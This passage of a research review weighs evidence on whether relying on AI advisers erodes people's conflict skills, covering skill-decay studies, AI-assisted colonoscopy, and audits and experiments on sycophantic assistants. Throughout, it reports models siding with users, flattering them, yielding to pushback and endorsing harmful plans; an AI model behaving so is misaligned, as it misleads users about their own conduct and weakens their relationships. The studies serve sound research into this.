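*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) covers skills closer to handling conflict. This dissertation combined 111 results from 35 manuscripts on work-related training, including tasks without an important physical component, such as giving a presentation. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations. For gaps in practice longer than a day, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear increase as the gap lengthened. No gap was longer than 180 days.

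Wang's and Tatel's results make it hard to say whether conflict skills fade faster or slower than average. Wang found that people lost most on tasks with moderate mental demands and little physical work, which describes much of a difficult conversation. But a quarrel is also complex and realistic. Wang found only modest losses on complex tasks, and Tatel found that people retained complex and realistic tasks better than simple laboratory ones.

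Follow-up studies of empathy courses involve more relevant skills, but they measure whether a course's benefits last through ordinary life, not what happens when people stop using a skill. The medical students who lost their gains and the healthcare staff who kept theirs for 18 months all continued talking to people, and they may have kept using what they learned or slipped back into old habits. The staff may have done better because their work gave them regular reasons to use the training.

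A test of complete disuse would require adults to avoid disagreement for months, which hardly anyone could do. A man who takes every serious quarrel to an AI assistant still has a colleague who resents his lateness and a sister who thinks he should visit more often. Heavy AI use might considerably reduce his practice at handling conflict, but it would not eliminate it.

### An illustration for adults

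The sum below is an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that conflict skills faded at the average monthly rate for accuracy, and that the man had no conflicts at all for a year. Leaving out the loss at the start, he would lose

0.08 × 12 = 0.96 standard deviations

Suppose instead that AI removed a tenth of his practice, and that the loss shrank in proportion:

0.96 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1 standard deviations

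A loss of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Including the loss at the start would raise the figure only to about 0.12. The person's friends would be unlikely to notice a loss this small, and only a very large study could detect it.

The true loss from reduced practice alone is probably smaller. The calculation assumes that someone who gets nine-tenths of the usual practice suffers a tenth of the decay, but even occasional practice seems to prevent much of the loss, and someone who still handles nine quarrels in ten gets far more than that. The loss would also be unlikely to grow by another 0.1 every year, because the remaining quarrels would keep rebuilding the skill.

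The calculation could still be too optimistic, even if it uses the right rate of decay. The man may take his hardest quarrels to the assistant and handle only the trivial ones himself, and so lose the practice that would have taught him most. He may also go into the remaining quarrels surer that he is right, and learn less from them. Retention studies compare practice with no practice, so they do not measure the effect of practice that teaches people the wrong lesson, as seems to have happened to the counsellors who practised without feedback.

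### Doctors who kept practising with AI beside them

In medicine, some experts have kept doing their job but with regular help from AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

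If the AI caused that drop, then within three months experts became about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma, even though they kept working. That is a much bigger effect than the illustration above predicts for a partial loss of practice.

But the study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them. Zhou notes that the patients differed and that Budzyń's team did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. However, the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate, not lowered it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and describes the Polish result as an early signal.

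A Norwegian trial then failed to find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
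|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did reliably better or worse after AI than before it. Six doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, partly because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

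Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. They also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking the screen. Doctors who have come to expect prompts might still have the same ability but search less thoroughly without them, then return to their old habits after a few weeks.

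Longer-term data seem reassuring but are hard to interpret. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline over three years of AI use, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result. Pedersen and colleagues reply that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

Something similar could happen to a person who relies on an agreeable adviser. While he has the assistant, he might put less thought into the quarrels he handles alone, then think harder again after he gives it up. He would have handled conflicts with his friends less well in the meantime, but his skills would not have eroded.

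### Skills that people never learn

The decay rates do not apply to the 14-year-old, because she has not yet learned the skill. She also cannot count on fast relearning, which helps only people who once had the skill.

School closures during the pandemic came close to an experiment in reduced practice because they separated millions of children from their classmates. In 2022, nursery staff in England told inspectors from Ofsted, the schools regulator, that some children needed more help with sharing and taking turns. That fits the idea that children learn these skills from each other. But the pandemic also brought illness, money worries and more screen time, and many children still quarrelled with their brothers and sisters at home. Staff impressions can't separate these influences. It would be more useful to know whether the affected children caught up after a year or two back at school,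 because a delay is much less serious than never learning the skill.

Programming offers a cleaner test of whether AI help interferes with learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced Python programmers to complete two tasks using a software library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the research was done. The difference was large (d = 0.74), and the AI group did not finish the tasks reliably faster.

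The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. This is close to Perry's argument for social friction. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the AI group would have caught up with a little more practice.

### Giving up sooner

AI help may also make people less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some of them with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

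| | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three early problems, but participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

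Skipping problems reflects willingness more than ability. Participants lost no money by skipping, and after ten minutes of instant answers, a person may find the next problem tedious. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone hours or days later, so they don't know whether the effect lasts. Still, persistence matters in repairing a friendship, because a first apology often gets a cold reply and the man would have to try again.

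### Answers and hints

How people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. In Liu's second experiment, people who mostly asked AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's study, four programmers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent.

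These comparisons are weaker than they look because people chose how to use the AI. Liu's participants who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89 per cent of the problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who never had it. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so they were probably more motivated or more able to begin with.

Using AI can improve how well people later work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among participants who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work alone.

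Advice about a quarrel can differ in the same way. An assistant that tells the man he did nothing wrong gives him an answer, while one that asks how the third cancellation looked to his friend gives him something closer to a hint. If the pattern carries over, he would learn less from being given the answer.

The result may not carry over fully to conflict, which differs from these tasks in ways that could make the harm larger or smaller. Fractions have right answers, and Liu's assistant had the correct solution to every problem, so participants who copied it at least saw how the problem worked. An agreeable adviser can give the man a wrong answer about his own conduct, and he may have no way to check it.

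An AI can solve a whole fraction problem for someone, but it can handle only part of a quarrel. It can tell someone he was right in an argument with a friend, or write his apology for him. He still gets practice at handling conflict, because he has to see his friend, listen to her reply and decide what to do about it.

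## Usage records and surveys: how often people bring conflicts to AI, and how often it takes their side

Researchers have used surveys, records of real conversations, and tests that give the same quarrels to many models to estimate how often people bring conflicts to AI and how often it takes their side. None of this evidence measures how well people handle conflict.

### Who asks AI about personal matters

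Using AI for personal matters is now common, at least in the United States, where 27 per cent of adults who use the internet do it, according to *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). A Korean news report on the same survey, *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* by 김 (2026), adds that the share was similar across races, sexes and levels of education. Half of these users said that talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed or angry, and some of them were presumably angry with another person.

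Surveys of narrower groups, such as those covering only AI users, give higher figures. Век's *Почти половина пользователей ИИ обсуждают с ним личную жизнь* (2026) summarises an American Psychological Association survey in which 49 per cent of AI users said they talk to AI as they would to a friend and 47 per cent said they use it for psychological support.

For younger people, Cheng and colleagues cite two surveys from 2025. Nearly a third of US teenagers surveyed by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, said they had talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". Nearly half of the respondents under 30 in *Singles in America* had asked AI for relationship advice. Cheng's team describes these respondents as American adults, but the survey covered only single people, who may want dating advice more often than married people.

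These figures don't separate quarrels from other personal matters, or one-time use from regular use. Someone who once asked AI what to wear on a first date and someone who asks it every week whether her boyfriend is being unreasonable would both count as having sought relationship advice. To learn how often people ask about conflicts, researchers need records of what users typed.

### What people ask Claude

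The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled 1 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026, and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. An AI classifier then identified roughly 38,000 of these, about 6 per cent, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives rather than asking for facts or general opinions.

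Of these, 27 per cent were about health, 26 per cent about careers, 12 per cent about relationships and 11 per cent about money. The relationship category is only a rough measure of how often people bring up conflict. It includes questions about how to talk to a crush, and it leaves out many quarrels with a boss or a teenage son, which Anthropic would probably have counted under careers or parenting.

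A second classifier, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all guidance conversations but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38 per cent. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

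One of Anthropic's models was therefore grading the company's other models, and it could have missed the kinds of flattery it tends to produce itself. Staff checked a small number of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

Multiplying the three shares gives the proportion of all conversations in which Claude gave a sycophantic reply about a relationship:

0.06 × 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.0018

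That is about 0.18 per cent, or one conversation in 550. Someone who had ten conversations a week with Claude would average about one of this kind a year, which seems far too few to weaken any skill.

But few people are likely to be average in this respect. The same 0.18 per cent could arise if 1 per cent of users received such replies in 18 per cent of their conversations and everyone else never received one. Anthropic's figures can't show whether the replies are spread evenly or concentrated in this way, because filtering for unique users removed most of the information about how often the same person comes back. Someone who took three quarrels a week to Claude would have about 156 such conversations a year, and at a rate of 25 per cent, 39 of them would be sycophantic. The worry about lost skills is mainly about these frequent users, and no one has published a count of them.

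The average may also be wrong for other assistants. Anthropic says its users are not representative of the population, and people who choose a companion app probably spend much more of their time there on personal matters.

### Why relationship advice goes wrong more often

Anthropic attributes Claude's sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to users arguing with it. Users pushed back in 21 per cent of these conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without.

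However, the extra pushback explains very little of the 16-point gap between the sycophancy rate for relationships and the rate for guidance as a whole. Six more conversations with pushback in every hundred, each 9 percentage points more likely to involve sycophancy, would raise the rate by only about half a point (0.06 × 9 ≈ 0.5). Pushback may have a stronger effect when the conversation is about a quarrel than when it is about a pension. Claude may also have sided with users from the start because it heard only their side, which Anthropic mentions as a second difficulty.

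Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial conversations about relationships, and trained its next models on them. To stress-test the new models, staff took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if they had written the earlier replies. Changing course is harder in this setup because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

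In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This gave the user something to consider without simply taking their side or condemning them.

The stress test used only conversations that had already gone wrong and that users had chosen to send in as feedback, so the improvement does not mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25 per cent to about 12. Anthropic also says that much else changed between the two models, so it can't tell how much the new training data contributed.

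### The audit of 11 models

Anthropic had no human advisers to compare Claude with. Cheng and colleagues did, in the audit they carried out before their experiments on users. They tested 11 models on three sets of material:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a reply from a professional columnist or a highly rated reply from Reddit, a discussion site
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had said yes
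- 6,560 statements in which people described doing or planning something potentially harmful, such as deceiving someone

For the first and third sets, an AI judge labelled each reply, and the researchers calculated an endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = affirming replies ÷ (affirming replies + disapproving replies)

The paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the 49 appears to be a difference in percentage points. It matches the average of the differences for the three sets, which were 48, 51 and 47 points. On the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. In the preprint's tables, Cheng and colleagues report rates for the 11 models of 77 to 94 per cent, with an average of about 87. That is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high, whereas a 49 per cent relative increase would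 have produced a rate of 58 per cent.

The endorsement rate excludes replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority for both models and humans. If those replies are included, the same tables show that human advisers explicitly approved of the user's action in 12 per cent of replies and explicitly disapproved in 19 per cent. The models approved in between 11 and 40 per cent and disapproved in only 2 to 7 per cent. Some models therefore approved about as often as people did, but all of them disapproved much less often. For someone who needs practice at tolerating criticism, the lack of disapproval may matter more than the extra approval.

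When the models had to give a one-word verdict on the Reddit disputes, they cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases. When they could answer freely, they did so in 56 per cent. The human rate was zero only because Cheng's team had picked posts where the community blamed the poster. A model choosing between the two verdicts at random would also have cleared about half of the posters, so this result alone can't show whether the models were flattering posters or judging disputes poorly.

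The models differed most in how often they endorsed the harmful statements. The average was 47 per cent, with a range from 22 per cent for the lowest model to 71 per cent for the highest. One person planned to make someone wait an unspecified time for a video call, without an explanation. GPT-5 described this as setting a boundary and offered ways to word it. Gemini called it passive-aggressive and said it would probably damage the relationship.

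Cheng's team ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so the results are a poor guide to what a user would hear today.

### Telling both sides of a quarrel to the same model

A better test for flattery is to describe one dispute from each party's point of view and see whether the model sides with whoever is speaking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 disputes from the same Reddit forum. They ran each dispute through the consumer apps that most people use and through the developer interfaces that most researchers use to test models. They collected the app results in April and May 2026. The table gives the share of disputes in which the model told both parties they were not at fault.

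| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

If the man who cancelled three dinners and the friend who waited for him had each asked the ChatGPT app who was at fault, there might have been a nearly 50% chance that it would tell both they had done nothing wrong. Each would then expect the other to apologise when they next spoke. Random verdicts would clear both parties in a quarter of disputes, so guessing alone can't explain the three higher figures for the apps.

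Three of the four models were roughly twice as likely to side with both parties in the app as through the developer interface. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may instruct their apps to be warm, but could not check this. DeepSeek was less likely to side with both parties in the app, for unclear reasons. Because most people use the apps, studies that use only developer interfaces may understate how often AI takes the user's side.

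The test allowed only one-word verdicts, and some disputes may have been nobody's fault. Klem and Peters also measured subtler flattery in full replies, such as accepting the user's description of the situation without question, but the scoring of these replies was less reliable. In a sample of replies on which two human readers agreed, the readers found this kind of flattery in 30 per cent and the AI judge found it in 52 per cent. The judge's high rates, up to 93 per cent for ChatGPT's app, are probably overestimates.

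### Newer models under pressure

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. Another AI played a user who sent five messages, reacting to each reply and often pressing for agreement. The researchers separately scored whether the model gave in without good reason and whether it acknowledged what the user felt. A model could pass both tests by telling a hurt user that their feelings were understandable but their accusation against a friend was still unproven.

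The models were sycophantic in 26 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations, with GPT-6 Astra at 27 per cent. About a third of these failures were serious, and the rest were smaller lapses, such as a single sentence of undeserved praise. Failures were most common in conversations about family, friends and social life.

Pulipaka and colleagues built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and kept the harder of two versions where they could, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The tests are more useful for showing when models fail. About 94 per cent of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a researcher who recorded only that reply would have missed most of them. The model might first tell the man that three cancellations are a lot, then side with him after he writes that his friend knew how busy he was, that she always does this, and that he needs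 someone on his side.

Gemini had the highest rate in this test and the lowest in Klem and Peters's. The two teams used different versions of Gemini and measured different behaviour, so neither result shows that one company's assistant is the most or least agreeable in general. The differences between the tests also make it impossible to tell how much models have improved since Cheng's audit.

Developers could evidently make their assistants much less agreeable by changing their instructions, without retraining them. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64 to 7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's from 27 to 3. But the models also became colder. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent in conversations that tested how well it acknowledged feelings. Another set of instructions, which asked for both warmth and firmness, cut Gemini's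 sycophancy to 25 per cent and Astra's to 8 without making either colder. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

### Whether AI replaces other people

The records provide less evidence about whether AI replaces conversations with other people. In Anthropic's data, 22 per cent of people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also looked for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The other 78 per cent may have done so too, since someone asking about a quarrel has no particular reason to mention who else they consulted. Some of the 22 per cent may have used only digital sources, such as websites, and not spoken to anyone.

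김 also reports a poll of 1,110 young Korean job-seekers by the recruitment service Catch. Asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31 per cent said a friend, 26 per cent generative AI, 18 per cent family and 13 per cent a partner. Seventy per cent had confided in AI at some point, and 76 per cent of those had acted on its advice. But worries about finding work are different from quarrels, and the results don't show whom these people would have told before they had AI, or whether they went on to tell a friend as well.

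The teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey came closer to describing displacement, because they reported talking to an AI instead of a person. But a teenager who did this once would count the same as one who did it every week.

Some users also prefer AI's advice. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports polling by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, on adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice. More than half found it more helpful than their friends or family. They may go to AI first next time, but they may have found it more helpful because it agreed with them. In a Pew Research Center survey of the wider public, more Americans said chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).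 Neither poll measured what happened to the users' relationships.

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom people would otherwise have asked, and proposes interviewing them afterwards. The answer could vary greatly between users. Some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so the AI may not have replaced anyone. The same is true of the man with the cancelled dinners if he would otherwise have told nobody. But if he would have called his sister, who has also waited for him in restaurants, he missed hearing from someone who could have told him why his friend was angry.

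## What one agreeable conversation does: short experiments

Transcripts can show that an assistant took the user's side, but finding out how its reply changed what the user thought or did next requires assigning replies at random. Cheng and colleagues did this in three experiments with 2,405 US adults, published in *Science* with their audit of 11 models. In each, some participants received affirming replies about a quarrel and others received disapproving ones. Minutes later, participants rated how right they had been and whether they should make amends.

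### Imagined quarrels

In the first two experiments, Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Cheng and colleagues chose four Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They used GPT-4o's reply as the affirming one and had the model write a second reply in the same style, using the readers' arguments against the poster. Scientific American describes the AI behind the second reply as critical but still polite.

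Each participant read one dispute and one reply, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and answered questions on seven-point scales. One question asked how right or wrong their behaviour had been. Three more measured willingness to repair by asking whether they should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves so it would not happen again.

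### A real quarrel in a live chat

Participants in Study 3 discussed their own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues described four kinds of situation to recruits, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. They kept only people who had experienced something "very similar", which ruled out 881 of the 1,713 recruits. Another 32 failed an attention check, leaving 800.

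These people described their quarrel to a version of GPT-4o and talked it over for eight rounds. They could ask questions, argue or request a verdict. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored after affirmation than after disapproval.

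| | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a, imagined quarrel | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Study 2b, imagined quarrel | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Study 3, own quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own quarrels than when they imagined a stranger's. People imagining a stranger's dispute knew little about it beyond the post and the reply, and some may have answered as they thought the poster would feel. People discussing their own quarrel remembered the other person and had probably already formed a view, and some may have apologised long before the experiment.

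The confidence intervals for Study 3 imply effect sizes (Cohen's d) of roughly 0.6 for people's belief that they were right and 0.26 for their willingness to make amends. The second figure means that the average person who talked to the disapproving AI was more willing to make amends than about 60 per cent of those who talked to the affirming one.

Cheng and colleagues also give the fall in willingness as about 10 per cent, which puts the average near 4.4 for people whom the AI had affirmed and near 4.9 for the others. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the affirmed group leaned slightly towards making amends.

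In an exploratory analysis, the researchers examined participants' letters to the other person. People apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of letters after the AI disapproved of their conduct and 50 per cent after it affirmed it. A letter is closer to real behaviour than a rating, but the instructions in the imagined quarrels asked people to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong" just after an AI had told them which, so the letters may partly repeat its verdict. The percentages also don't measure how well people apologised.

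### Warm words and AI labels

A friendly tone does not seem to explain the effect. In Study 2a, some participants read replies written in the style of a close friend, while others read impersonal ones. Tone did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

In Study 2b, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants trusted the adviser more and rated the advice more highly, but affirming replies influenced both groups about equally. Knowing that an adviser is a machine may therefore offer little protection from this influence. Each group, defined by the type of reply and either its tone or its label, had only about 200 participants, so the studies may have been too small to detect modest differences.

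The experiments tested only two ways to counteract the effect, a change of tone and a change of label, and The Decoder reported that these attempts "failed entirely". The experiments did not test a reminder that the AI had heard only one side of the story, or a request to describe the quarrel as the other person would.

In Study 2b, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But they formed that opinion after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because it had persuaded them. In written comments, similar shares of people described the affirming AI (7 per cent) and the disapproving AI (8 per cent) as objective or unbiased. Stanford University reports a similar result from participants' ratings and concludes that users could not tell when an AI was overly agreeable.

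### The other person's point of view

Cheng and colleagues looked for a possible explanation in the live chats. The affirming model mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, and the disapproving model mentioned it much more often. The man may not think about how the third cancelled dinner looked to the friend who was waiting if the assistant never brings it up.

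That difference may come partly from the instructions. It is hard to tell someone that an action was unacceptable without mentioning the person it hurt. The analysis also covered only what the models wrote. Stanford University's summary says that users became "less empathetic", but none of the three experiments measured participants' empathy or perspective-taking.

### What the disapproving AI may have done

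All three experiments compared affirmation with disapproval, so either or both could have produced the difference between the groups. In Study 3, willingness to repair averaged 4.4 after affirmation and 4.9 after disapproval. If people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 4.9, affirmation accounts for the whole gap. If they would have averaged 4.4, disapproval accounts for it. An average in between would mean that both contributed.

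The results can't distinguish these possibilities, because participants rated their willingness only after the chat. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

The affirming model was a fairly realistic stand-in for commercial assistants. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue participants' conversations, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the affirming model's than to the disapproving model's. A consistently critical assistant is much rarer, since the models in the audit seldom disapproved explicitly. Without an agreeable adviser, the man would probably have talked to his sister or brooded alone rather than consulted a model instructed to disapprove of him.

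Greater willingness to apologise isn't always an improvement. Reddit readers had blamed the poster in every imagined quarrel, so the affirming reply was wrong by at least one outside standard. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues sought ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case. The disapproving model told users they were wrong regardless, and may have persuaded some to apologise when they had done little wrong. Study 3 is therefore stronger evidence that an AI's verdict influences people than that affirmation made them misjudge their quarrels.

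### A neutral comparison

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares sycophantic AI with a neutral AI, to separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism. For each neutral reply, GPT-4o first answered without instructions about whose side to take, and a second pass then removed any remaining approving language. Cheng and Cinoo Lee, one of her co-authors on the *Science* paper, also worked on this research.

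One of the team's experiments, with 1,099 participants, tested how people thought about the other side of a conflict. The researchers preregistered it, recording their plans in advance. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and they did no worse on perspective-taking.

This is the most direct evidence from a short experiment on any of the three conflict skills, and it shows no detectable harm. Ibrahim and colleagues report the result in a footnote, without an effect size. If they divided participants evenly between two groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be the estimate plus or minus about 0.12 standard deviations. A loss of perspective-taking greater than about 0.24 standard deviations would then be hard to reconcile with the result, but a smaller loss could have gone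 undetected.

### Why the two results may differ

The choice of comparison could explain much of the disagreement. Most people probably start with some sympathy for their own side, so an AI that agrees with them may change little, while one that condemns them gives them something new to consider. If so, much of the difference in Cheng's experiments came from the AI's disapproval, which would explain why the difference disappeared when Ibrahim's team used a neutral AI as the comparison.

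The researchers also measured different things, so both sets of results could be correct. A person can feel more justified without blaming the other side more. The man might come away thinking he was right to rest that evening and still understand why his friend was hurt. He would then score high on belief in being right, low on willingness to apologise, and normally on perspective-taking.

The two teams also defined affirmation differently. Cheng's model treated the user's actions as justified, whatever the user thought of them. Ibrahim and colleagues designed their sycophantic AI to support the user's own views and reasoning, so it might have agreed with a user who felt guilty that an apology was due.

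Users may also have heard approval in the neutral AI's replies, as Cheng's team found with neutral wording. If so, both groups received some affirmation, and the comparison would understate its effect. Ibrahim's team confirmed that participants noticed a difference between the two AIs, so the comparison is unlikely to have failed completely. But that check doesn't show how people would have thought about the conflict without any AI.

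### Arguments about politics

Research on political opinions better separates the effects of agreement and criticism. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments' design.

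In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, some with one that questioned it, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about dogs and cats. Participants rated their position on gun control and how certain they were of it before and after the conversation.

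Across three experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that agreement made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreement made them less so. If quarrels work the same way, affirmation and criticism each contributed to the gap that Cheng's team found, and the effect of affirmation alone would be smaller than the *Science* results suggest.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from information. Some chatbots gave facts supporting the user's side or the opposing side, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. People became more extreme and certain mainly because of one-sided facts, and they enjoyed the conversation mainly because of validation.

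An assistant usually knows only what the user has typed about a private quarrel, so it has few independent facts to offer and might change the man's mind less than it would in an argument about gun control. But it can offer interpretations that sound like facts. If it tells him that his friend's message was an attempt to control him, he has a new reason to think he is right, even though the assistant can't know her motives.

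Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This could make them quicker to dismiss criticism, such as a friend telling them they lack empathy. But the experiments measured self-rated empathy, and in the Lend an Ear trial such ratings were almost unrelated to performance.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If developers make an assistant more critical, users may therefore dismiss its criticism as bias, especially when they most need to hear it.

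### Talking to someone else afterwards

A person who feels understood by an AI might have less reason to discuss a problem with anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this possibility in three steps, again with US adults.

In an initial survey, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted when they needed advice, half from someone close to them and half from an AI. People wanted far more emotional support from the person (d = 0.77), and more validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They wanted practical advice about equally from both.

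In Study 2, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI felt they got more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more validation (d = 0.73), but not reliably better information. Emotional support and validation were also what people had mainly wanted from friends and family.

In Study 3, 592 people each named a friend, relative or partner they would normally turn to, discussed their situation with one of the two AIs, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

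The differences are small, and the evidence for the first is fairly weak (p = 0.03). But criticism cannot explain them, because the comparison was with a neutral AI. They appeared after one conversation, and both were slightly larger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

The missed conversation would be with a confidant, not necessarily with the other person in a quarrel. If the man feels he has talked about the dinners enough, he may not call his sister, who could have told him that he does the same to her. He would miss that correction even if he still spoke to his friend. But Study 3 recorded only what people expected, not whether they later called anyone.

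### Why people choose the agreeable adviser

People could avoid some of these effects by choosing a more balanced assistant, but most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' Study 5 preferred a sycophantic one. The 500 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with each of a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without being told which was which, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

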